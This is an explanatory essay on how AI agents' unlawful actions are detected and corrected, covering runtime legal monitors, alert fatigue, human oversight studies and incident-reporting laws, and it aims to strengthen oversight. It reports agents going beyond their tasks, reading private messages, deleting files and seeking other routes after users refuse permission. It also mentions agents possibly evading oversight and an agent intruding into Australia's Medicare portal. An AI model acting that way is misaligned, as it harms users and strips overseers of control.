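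Several recent proposals would check an AI agent's actions against the law before those actions take effect. Blocking an unlawful action prevents the harm, and merely flagging it can still shorten the delay before legal correction.

Blycha and colleagues propose a system in which every registered agent would carry a machine-readable legal document. Before each act, software would evaluate the document together with the legislation and court rulings then in force. It would apply precise clauses as fixed rules and use a model to interpret vaguer ones. A new ruling could therefore reach every agent as soon as somebody added it to the system, though people would still have to decide what it meant for each kind of act. The responsible person could also revoke an agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues list testing the system in practice among their open questions.

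In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose a checkpoint between a company's AI systems and its data. It would permit, modify or block each action, or refer it to a person, and would keep a record that nobody could secretly alter. They aim for a decision in less than a tenth of a second, a design target based on the speed of ordinary network software. They have tested the idea only on paper, against three past incidents. The record might be the most useful part, because if the checkpoint wrongly approved thousands of unlawful actions, investigators could at least establish which system took each action and which rule allowed it.

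In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose that a policy estimate the probability that an agent's next action breaks a rule, given everything the agent has done so far. They discuss a working version of the software, but treat the accuracy of those probabilities as an open problem. This is the ground truth problem again, because checking whether actions with a 10% score are unlawful one time in ten requires knowing which of them were unlawful. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with the company Kyvvu, so independent tests would be valuable.

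*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* goes further by testing its GDPR checker on four case studies whose tools came from published example agents, but these are still laboratory tests. There appear to be no published results from using any of the four proposals in a real organisation, so there is no field evidence yet that machine-speed legal monitoring shortens the delay.

Agents that work with outside services will be especially hard to monitor. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes an unsolved engineering problem: defining what an agent with many tools is allowed to do and checking that it stays within those bounds. An agent may also choose, mid-task, a tool from a company its provider has never dealt with. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems, but it does not make those outside companies cooperate.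 The information a monitor needs may therefore be in another company's records.

Most organisations are far from this kind of monitoring. In a March 2026 survey that Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite, only 38% monitored their AI systems from prompt to output, and 17% monitored what their agents sent each other. Even good technical monitoring misses many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Such failures should be easier for a monitor to detect than unlawful decisions, so a deployer that installs a legal monitor will still need to make it easy for the people affected to complain.

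## When does an alert lead someone to stop the system?

On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails about a fault, and nobody acted on them. After the stock market opened, the fault cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets.

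Knight had just installed new code on the servers that passed its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of order accidentally switched it on. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept buying and selling after orders were complete. Knight's software made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

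The emails began at about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before trading opened. They referred to the right system and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the losses.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of trades building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the software kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which switched on Power Peg there too.

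The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty on 16 October, more than 14 months after the losses. On average, Knight had lost that much every 70 seconds of trading. The delay did not prolong the harm, because the firm had stopped the software long before. A larger or quicker fine would probably not have helped, since Knight already had $460 million of its own money at stake. Only Knight's staff or its software could have stopped the losses in time.

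### A thousand alerts for ten breaches

Knight's emails all had the same cause. A monitor for rare breaches has a different problem, because most of its alerts will be false even if it is very accurate.

Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, and 10 of them are unlawful. A monitor catches 99% of the unlawful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones. It raises about 1,010 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. At five minutes per alert, the company needs 84 hours of review a day, or about eleven full-time reviewers. Each would see roughly one real breach a day among more than 90 false alarms.

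If *π* is the share of actions that are unlawful, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of lawful actions that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alerts that are real = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

In this example, about 1% of alerts are real. Catching every unlawful action would barely change that share, but reducing the false-alarm rate *f* to 0.001% would make half of the alerts real and cut review time to less than two hours a day. The company could also have a slower model re-examine alerts before a person sees them. If that model cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, reviewers could check the remaining 59 alerts in about five hours, but they would miss one more breach a day.

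An alert is more likely to be real when something goes badly wrong. If a faulty update made 1,000 actions a day unlawful, about half of the alerts would be real. But by then the reviewers may have spent months dismissing nearly every alert.

### What doctors do with warnings

Hospitals have long experience with people overriding alerts. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, software often shows a warning that the doctor can accept or override. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reviewed 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an analysis that has not been peer reviewed, put the rate at about 80%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

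Overriding an alert is sometimes reasonable. At a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts in 2020. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Many had apparently taken the advice and still prescribed the drug, although choosing a stock reason is also a quick way to dismiss a warning. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

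Doctors seem to pay more attention to fewer, more relevant alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the centre cut alerts by 75%, doctors accepted the system more readily.

Another system warned doctors when a patient's genes made certain painkillers riskier. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. Of the overridden warnings, 845 concerned patients who had taken such a painkiller before, presumably without obvious harm. For the other patients, doctors overrode 4% of the warnings. The 80–90% rates come from different drugs and hospitals, so the comparison is loose, but doctors seem willing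 to follow an alert that gives them new information.

### People watching AI decisions

People overseeing an AI system may find it harder than doctors do to recognise a bad decision. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from.

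This is less surprising if an overseer sees too few decisions to notice a pattern. Motives also mattered. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that in interviews and workshops for the same project, professionals often put their company's interests before fairness.

People sometimes override software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which people frequently overrode AI. One study found a group of judges who did better than the tool. Training and selection could therefore help, if an organisation can find out which overseers use their discretion well.

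Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested oversight of AI agents more directly. In a simulation, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent that handled their email and a trip. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the task. The other seven, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond it.

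| How participants controlled the agent | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Decided only on actions that an AI reviewer referred to them | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The AI reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions and only three necessary ones, so 70% of its alerts flagged real overreach, compared with 1% in the example of a million actions. Participants still allowed 46% of the overreaching actions, so false alarms cannot fully explain why people fail to stop an agent. The prompts described each action but did not say why it might be a problem. An alert explaining that the user had not asked for the action might have worked better, though Yan did not test this.

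The people who set rules in advance mostly chose "ask", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups still felt they had a lot of control. The stakes were imaginary, and some of the overreach was harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. But more than a third of the participants who checked every action allowed the agent to read private messages.

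### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs an alert that identifies the action and the rule it may break, enough time to check the alert, and the competence to judge it. The overseer also needs the authority to stop the system without asking a manager first, and must not suffer for stopping it over a false alarm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against measuring overseers by how much work they get through. A benefits officer with a target of 40 files a day has a reason to approve the software's decisions quickly. Robodebt's senior officials had the authority to act on warnings, but doing so would have required them to admit their own mistake.

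*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also lists ways to keep oversight from becoming automatic. An organisation can make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, ask them for reasons whether they agree or disagree with it, and check a sample of the decisions they approved. These steps take time, so they suit a small number of important decisions.

The EU's AI Act covers some of these needs. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

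Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or protects an overseer who stops a system by mistake, although "support" could arguably include both. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls only on the provider. But the deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles and what happens to someone who falls behind. Awareness may not be enough, either. In a 2023 study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries from scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

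*AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that reinforcement learning could lead an agent to evade oversight. A stop button would then help only if the overseer could still see what the agent was doing.

### Proving that the overseer can really intervene

A customer or regulator can check whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but it is harder to check whether that person would catch a failure. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models a financial way for a provider of AI-based services to show that it has capable people to step in. The provider promises to pay its customers a large sum if the service fails. A provider without such people would have to pay too often, so only a provider that has them can afford the promise.

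The promised payment has to exceed the customer's loss because some failures cannot be proved. If a failure costs €100,000 and the customer can prove it 60% of the time, the provider must promise at least €167,000, or 1.67 times the loss. The multiple must be higher if the software that checks the work shares a base model with the software that produced it, since both may make the same mistake.

Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise, however, because contract law often limits penalties that exceed the actual loss. English courts have since 2015 allowed larger sums if they are proportionate to a legitimate interest. Bauer's model makes three assumptions about how courts would apply this test:

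- A court enforces the full sum if it accepts human backup as a legitimate interest, and otherwise only the actual loss.
- It accepts that interest only if the multiple that businesses currently expect courts to enforce is high enough to show which providers have real backup.
- Cases differ in how high that multiple must be.

This leads to an equation for how expectations change:

*m*′ = 1 + *λ* × *S*(*m*)

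Businesses currently expect courts to enforce *m* times the actual loss, and will next expect *m*′ times the loss. *S*(*m*) is the share of cases in which *m* is high enough, and courts can add up to *λ* times the actual loss to the amount they enforce. If businesses expect courts to enforce only the actual loss, *m* is 1 and *S* is zero. Courts then see no human backup to protect, so *m* stays at 1.

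With Bauer's figures for England, *λ* is 3, and the expected multiple of the loss can settle at either 1 or 4. It rises towards 4 from anywhere above 1.77 and falls to 1 from anywhere below. If insurers stopped covering AI failures, providers might be unable to back promises above 1.77 times the loss. If that lasted long enough, expectations would fall to 1 and stay there even after insurance returned.

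This is a logical result rather than a forecast. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, took the figures from legal sources instead of measuring them. He or she knows of no court that has accepted human backup as a legitimate interest. Companies might also escape the trap easily by wording their contracts differently. The promise protects only paying customers, not rejected job applicants or benefit claimants.

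A deployer or regulator may be able to test oversight more simply by putting decisions it knows to be unlawful into an overseer's normal workload and counting how many the overseer stops. This would take some staff time, but it could show within days whether the overseer was more than a formality.

### Log, notify, hold or pause

An organisation can respond to different alerts in different ways. The cheapest response is to log the flagged action, which mainly means paying for storage and accepting the risk of keeping sensitive data. The log can later help to identify victims and causes, but it does not stop anything. Knight's unread emails were in effect a log.

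When an alert notifies a person, reviewers spend time checking it, 84 hours a day in the earlier example, and the system keeps running while they check. This is acceptable when the organisation can reverse the action, for instance by repaying a wrongly cut benefit within a day or two.

The software can wait for approval before taking actions that cannot be undone. If 1% of the million daily actions are irreversible, a company that holds all of them must review 10,000 a day, which takes 833 hours at five minutes each. Yan's participants took eight seconds per action when they checked everything. At that speed the review would take 22 hours, but the participants missed about 40% of the overreach. If the company holds only the irreversible actions that the monitor has also flagged, it may have about ten a day to review, which would take less than an hour at five minutes each, but it would miss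 any breach that the monitor missed.

Holding actions for approval also delays lawful ones, and users may turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and people's files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the action would do to their files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether the user can undo an action. It also notes that agents look for another way to do the task after a user refuses permission, so refusing one command may not stop the agent.

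A person may also need to see earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. Sending a spreadsheet to a supplier might be fine, unless the agent copied patients' names into it earlier. Holding an action for human review still relies on the reviewer giving the right answer, which Waymo's remote assistant did not do when a car stopped for a school bus in Austin.

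The most drastic response is to pause the system automatically. Knight built up unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or $2.5 million a second on average. The account that held these trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. At that average pace, even an automatic limit of $200 million would have stopped the trading in under 90 seconds, when the positions were about 3% of their final size. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading.

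An automatic pause needs a much more reliable trigger than a notification does. If 1% of alerts are real, pausing after each one makes sense only if a real breach does more than 100 times as much harm as a pause. The company in the example would also pause its agents about 1,010 times a day.

A cumulative-sum monitor, which adds up evidence over many actions, is a better trigger. But at a million actions a day, a setting that allows one false alarm per million actions would still cause a needless pause every day. Allowing one per billion would reduce that to one in almost three years. The monitor would then need about 500 checked actions instead of 335 to detect a rise in the share of unlawful actions from 1% to 5%, which is a small added delay at this volume.

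The organisation also has to decide what happens during a pause. A benefits agency could suspend new cuts but keep making payments, so that a false alarm would cost it something without leaving claimants short of money. But a driverless car that stops on a motorway may create a new danger.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Some alerts require action by people outside the company. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police. The alert concerned a user's possible violence, not an unlawful decision by the software, but OpenAI's staff also had to decide whether the evidence justified acting.

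O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to contact the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI's threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026).

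An OpenAI statement in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) says the company found the account through a search for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", so the reviewers knew of a possible link to violence. O'Leary's letter does not describe the conversations. The Wall Street Journal reported that they contained violent scenarios and that employees discussed telling the police, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, citing the same newspaper, adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that company leaders overruled some who wanted to call the police. Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, so it has an interest in this version of events.

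The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for detecting returning users had missed, and shared it with the police.

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider the risk imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of its automated thresholds.

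The letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so at least some of the changes probably began before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have used the new criteria to re-examine accounts it had already banned, but the letter does not mention such a review. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

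Nobody can know whether a call in June would have prevented the attack, and a lower threshold also has drawbacks. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 50 of them discuss a real planned attack with it each year. If the company reports 80% of those 50 and wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the others, the police receive 40 correct reports and about 5,000 false ones. Officers might turn up at the home of a novelist or a distressed teenager, and people in crisis might stop confiding in the chatbot. More employees would also have to read private conversations.

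But if one in ten of the correct reports prevented an attack, there would be four fewer attacks a year. Many people would accept 5,000 false reports for that, at least if the police responded carefully. The real numbers could be very different. Companies would need to publish how many users they report and how many of those reports prove justified before anyone could judge the threshold properly.

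The privacy objection is much weaker when a company warns others about its own system. OpenAI could have told Australia about its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal without revealing any customer's conversations, because the agent was working for OpenAI. A false alarm would have taken the portal's staff a few hours to check. Companies should therefore send such warnings on much weaker evidence than they need to report a customer to the police.

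## Do mandatory incident reports bring regulators in sooner?

Several laws now require companies to report certain incidents to regulators. The EU's main rule is Article 73 of the AI Act. Its current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a *serious incident* to the authorities of the country where it happened. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office receives the reports for the systems it supervises.

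Under a separate part of the Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets fixed deadlines for this. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply to them from 1 January 2027. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. China's rules of November 2025 cover cybersecurity incidents on any network, whether or not AI is involved.

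| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline, and what starts the clock | Is the public told? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | provider to national authority or AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days after provider or deployer becomes aware; sooner if the causal link is clear | not required | set by national law; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office enforces |
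| EU code for general-purpose models | similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | provider to AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | not required | up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the Act itself |
| California, SB 53 | death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | developer to state emergency office | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
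| New York, RAISE Act | same definition as California | developer to state office | 72 hours after developer determines that an incident occurred | yearly report by the office | up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| NHTSA's order, as amended in 2025 | serious crashes, such as those with a death or an airbag deployment; monthly reports of lesser ones | named manufacturers and operators to NHTSA | 5 days after notice of the crash, including from the media | yes, with some redactions | about $28,000 per violation per day, up to a cap |
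| China's incident rules | incidents above a set severity, such as a leak of a million people's data | network operator to cyberspace or other authority | 1 to 4 hours, in practice from discovery | not as a rule | under other cybersecurity laws; lighter for prompt reporters |

Only the two EU rules could apply to discriminatory hiring software, because they cover breaches of fundamental-rights law. Under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, an indirect causal link is enough, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). A provider might therefore have to report even if a human recruiter made the final decision on the software's advice. It is less certain that the rules would cover the imaginary benefits agency's mistake about back wages, because an error in applying benefits rules does not always violate a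 fundamental right.

### A duty with two starting dates

Lawyers and officials disagree about whether Article 73 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections of the AI Act, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties of providers and deployers. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions the Omnibus left unchanged began to apply on 2 August 2026.

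Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists the reporting duty as in force since that day for AI in regulated products. If that is right, a law meant to give companies more time made the duty start earlier for some of them. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, instead gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reports too.

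The wording favours the earlier date, but the bank's reading is more practical, because a provider can hardly report an incident with its high-risk system before the rules that make the system high-risk apply. A company fined in 2026 for a missing report would probably raise this defence.

Even if the duty applies, the provider may not hear about an incident, because the deployer's obligation to inform the provider is in one of the postponed sections. The draft guidance would give deployers 24 hours to do this (Taylor Wessing, 2025), but for now a benefits agency that notices a problem has no such deadline under the Act.

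The Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that buys hiring software in early 2027 and never has it redesigned could use it indefinitely without its provider having to report anything under Article 73.

### Ten thousand wrongs before the first deadline

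The Commission describes early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73 in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A report can be how the regulator first learns of a problem. But every deadline in the table starts only after somebody has noticed the incident, so a tighter deadline shortens the time between when the company discovers the incident and when the regulator does, but not the time it takes the company to discover it.

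The benefits agency's software began making 100 unlawful cuts a day on 1 March, and a charity phoned to alert the agency on 9 June. If the cuts counted as a serious incident and the 15-day clock started with that call, the report was due by 24 June. Article 73 then gives the authority seven days to take "appropriate measures". If it ordered the check suspended on 1 July, the software would have made about 12,200 unlawful cuts instead of 30,000. But 10,000 of those cuts happened before the call, and reducing the deadline from 15 days to two would prevent only another 1,300.

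The agency might also argue about when it became "aware". On 9 June it knew of some odd deductions, but it needed another 60 days to establish that the software had caused them. If the deadline ran only from that point, the report would not be due until 23 August, and there would be 6,000 more wrongful cuts. The definition of "aware" would therefore matter more than the length of the deadline. New York's wording is especially lenient because a developer can investigate for some time before it "determines" that an incident occurred. The EU code is stricter because it is enough to suspect with reasonable likelihood that the model was involved.

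The table applies each reporting deadline to OpenAI's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August 2026, 54 days after it happened, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The table assumes that the incident was reportable under each rule and treats 12 August as the date OpenAI became aware of it.

| Rule | Would the incident count? | Report due | Days before OpenAI's actual notice |
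|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | no, not a high-risk system on the EU market | 27 August | 14 |
| California, SB 53 | no known death, injury or catastrophic harm | 27 August | 14 |
| New York, RAISE Act | no, for the same reason, and not yet in force | 15 August | 26 |
| NHTSA's order | no vehicle involved | 17 August | 24 |
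| China's rules | no, outside China | 11 September, by the portal's operator | none |

Only the EU code comes close to covering the incident. It applies to a model's whole life cycle, which could include internal use, but OpenAI could argue that the intrusion was not serious or that the agent's model was not on the market. Any report would have gone to Brussels, and none of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

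If Australia had received a report within the code's five-day deadline, it would have learned of the intrusion 59 days after it happened instead of 83. Even a report sent within the hour would have come 54 days after the intrusion. The Chinese deadline is the shortest, but it would not have helped because it applies to the operator of the hacked network, which did not know about the intrusion until OpenAI's email.

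A short deadline is more useful when an incident is detected quickly, as with Grok's sexualised images. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which allows 15 days to report a breach of fundamental-rights law. If the 15 days had started at the feature's launch on 29 December, a report would have been due on 13 January. By then X had restricted the feature, and Ofcom had opened its investigation.

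### When it pays not to know

A duty that starts with knowledge can make ignorance attractive. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 20% chance that its hiring software discriminates unlawfully. A proper check costs €200,000. If the check finds a breach, the employer must report it and will pay €5 million in fines and compensation. If the employer doesn't check, there is a 10% chance that somebody else discovers an existing breach, which would cost €20 million. Looking pays only if:

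*c* + *k* × *S* < *k* × *q* × *F*

Here *c* is the cost of the check, *k* the chance that there is a breach, *S* the cost of reporting it, *q* the chance that an outsider finds it, and *F* the cost if an outsider does. Checking has an expected cost of €1.2 million and not checking €400,000, so an employer interested only in money would not check the software.

Regulators could make checking the cheaper option in several ways. They could cut the cost of a self-reported breach to €500,000, so that checking would cost €300,000 on average. They could inspect more often and raise the chance of outside discovery to 40%, so that not checking would cost €1.6 million on average. Or they could penalize the failure to check, and an expected penalty above €800,000 would be enough.

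Companies do not always act on this calculation. A company may fear that a hidden fault will get worse, or its engineers may be curious. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in its own records, but only after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, so its example is weak evidence about companies that have had no such scare.

### A duty to look

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. A provider that gathers no data would be breaking the law even if nobody proved a serious incident. The doubts about when Article 73 starts to apply also affect this duty. The Omnibus dropped a plan for a binding monitoring template and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their products, but also makes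 it easier for them to design monitoring that detects few problems.

Another change in the Omnibus could help more with discrimination. It lets more providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Employers who lack the data to compare rejection rates now have a harder time blaming privacy law, but the change doesn't require them to check for bias.

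The EU code requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving their models. They must also tell customers, users and others how to report incidents. These sources might have revealed Grok's images, but not an intrusion that only OpenAI's own logs recorded. The code only commits signatories to "consider" a list of methods for monitoring the model itself.

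A legislature could also count the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have found the incident. A company that ignored its own logs for six months would then have missed the deadline, even if its managers didn't know about the incident. Courts would need time to decide what a careful company would have done, but the rule would remove most of the advantage of not looking.

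The other remedy is to lower penalties for operators that report promptly. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm is unsure whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, a regulator could still use the facts in the report to justify a fine. China's rules go further by allowing authorities to reduce or waive penalties for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported in time, and to punish concealment more severely.

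### Complaints and whistleblowers

Outsiders and employees can start the process without waiting for the company. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's three channels for this. Anyone can use the general complaints tool to report a suspected violation by a provider or deployer that the office supervises, but they must give their identity and contact details. Companies that build products on another firm's model have a separate channel, which is not anonymous either. Employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider can use a whistleblower tool that keeps them anonymous and lets the office ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

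The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable of the three for shortening the delay, because an engineer may know of a breach long before the company admits to being "aware" of it. People using the complaints tool have to recognise a violation from outside, which was the weak point of New York City's hiring law. They also have to give their names, which will not reassure companies that fear retaliation from their supplier.

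An anonymous external channel might have exposed the internal warnings about Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits sooner. But the AI Office's tool would not normally cover such cases, because it is limited to general-purpose models and systems the office supervises. A similar national channel for benefits software would fill a larger gap.

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An internal channel is of little use when managers don't want to know about a problem, so employees also need a way to report outside the company.

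### What pilots report

Aviation has the longest experience with protecting people who report safety problems. In 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

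The United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. The ten days run from the violation or from when the pilot noticed it or should have noticed it.

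There is stronger evidence from Denmark that people report more when they are protected. In 2001 the country made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, guaranteed confidentiality, and exempted controllers from punishment for most mistakes they reported within 72 hours. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, wrote that Naviair received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Some of the increase came from events that controllers had not previously had to report, and there was no comparison group. Still, the old system probably missed most of what went wrong.

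Protecting companies that report their own violations can fail to stop the violations. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the US aviation regulator that it had flown 46 planes on almost 60,000 flights without required inspections for cracks. Companies that disclosed a violation voluntarily could avoid fines if they stopped it. Southwest flew the planes on more than 1,400 further flights before completing the inspections, and an official at the regulator who was too close to the airline let it do so. A company should therefore lose its protection if it continues a violation after reporting it.

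### Late reports about medical devices

Makers of medical devices in the United States generally have 30 days to report a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction after learning of it. The AI laws have a similar design, and the results for devices are not encouraging. In 1986, when the system was new, congressional auditors estimated that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of less than 1% of device problems in hospitals.

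Compliance with the deadline is better but still incomplete. A 2025 *BMJ* study by Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% reached the FDA within 30 days, and at least 13.5% were late, most by more than five months. The rest had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. The study measured lateness from the date manufacturers said they had been notified, so it could not detect a manufacturer that gave a false date or never reported.

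Philips's breathing machines show how much depends on what a company decides to report. Foam inside the machines could break down and enter the patient's airway. From 2011 to April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to the foam. It then announced the problem and recalled the machines. Over the next three years, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports. Publicity surely prompted many reports unrelated to the foam. But Philips had received other complaints years before the recall, and earlier reports could have given the FDA a reason to investigate.

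### Reports about AI so far

The new AI laws have produced little evidence yet. California's emergency office will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027, the New York law has not taken effect, and companies' reports to the AI Office are confidential. NHTSA's crash reports are the best available substitute.

Mandatory incident reports have brought the regulator in at least once. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had hit gates, chains and similar objects, drawing partly on reports required by its order. Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars a year later, after it had updated their software. The first of these crashes happened in December 2022, so even with mandatory reports the agency took about 17 months to open a case. A single collision with a gate looks minor, and NHTSA needed several to see a pattern.

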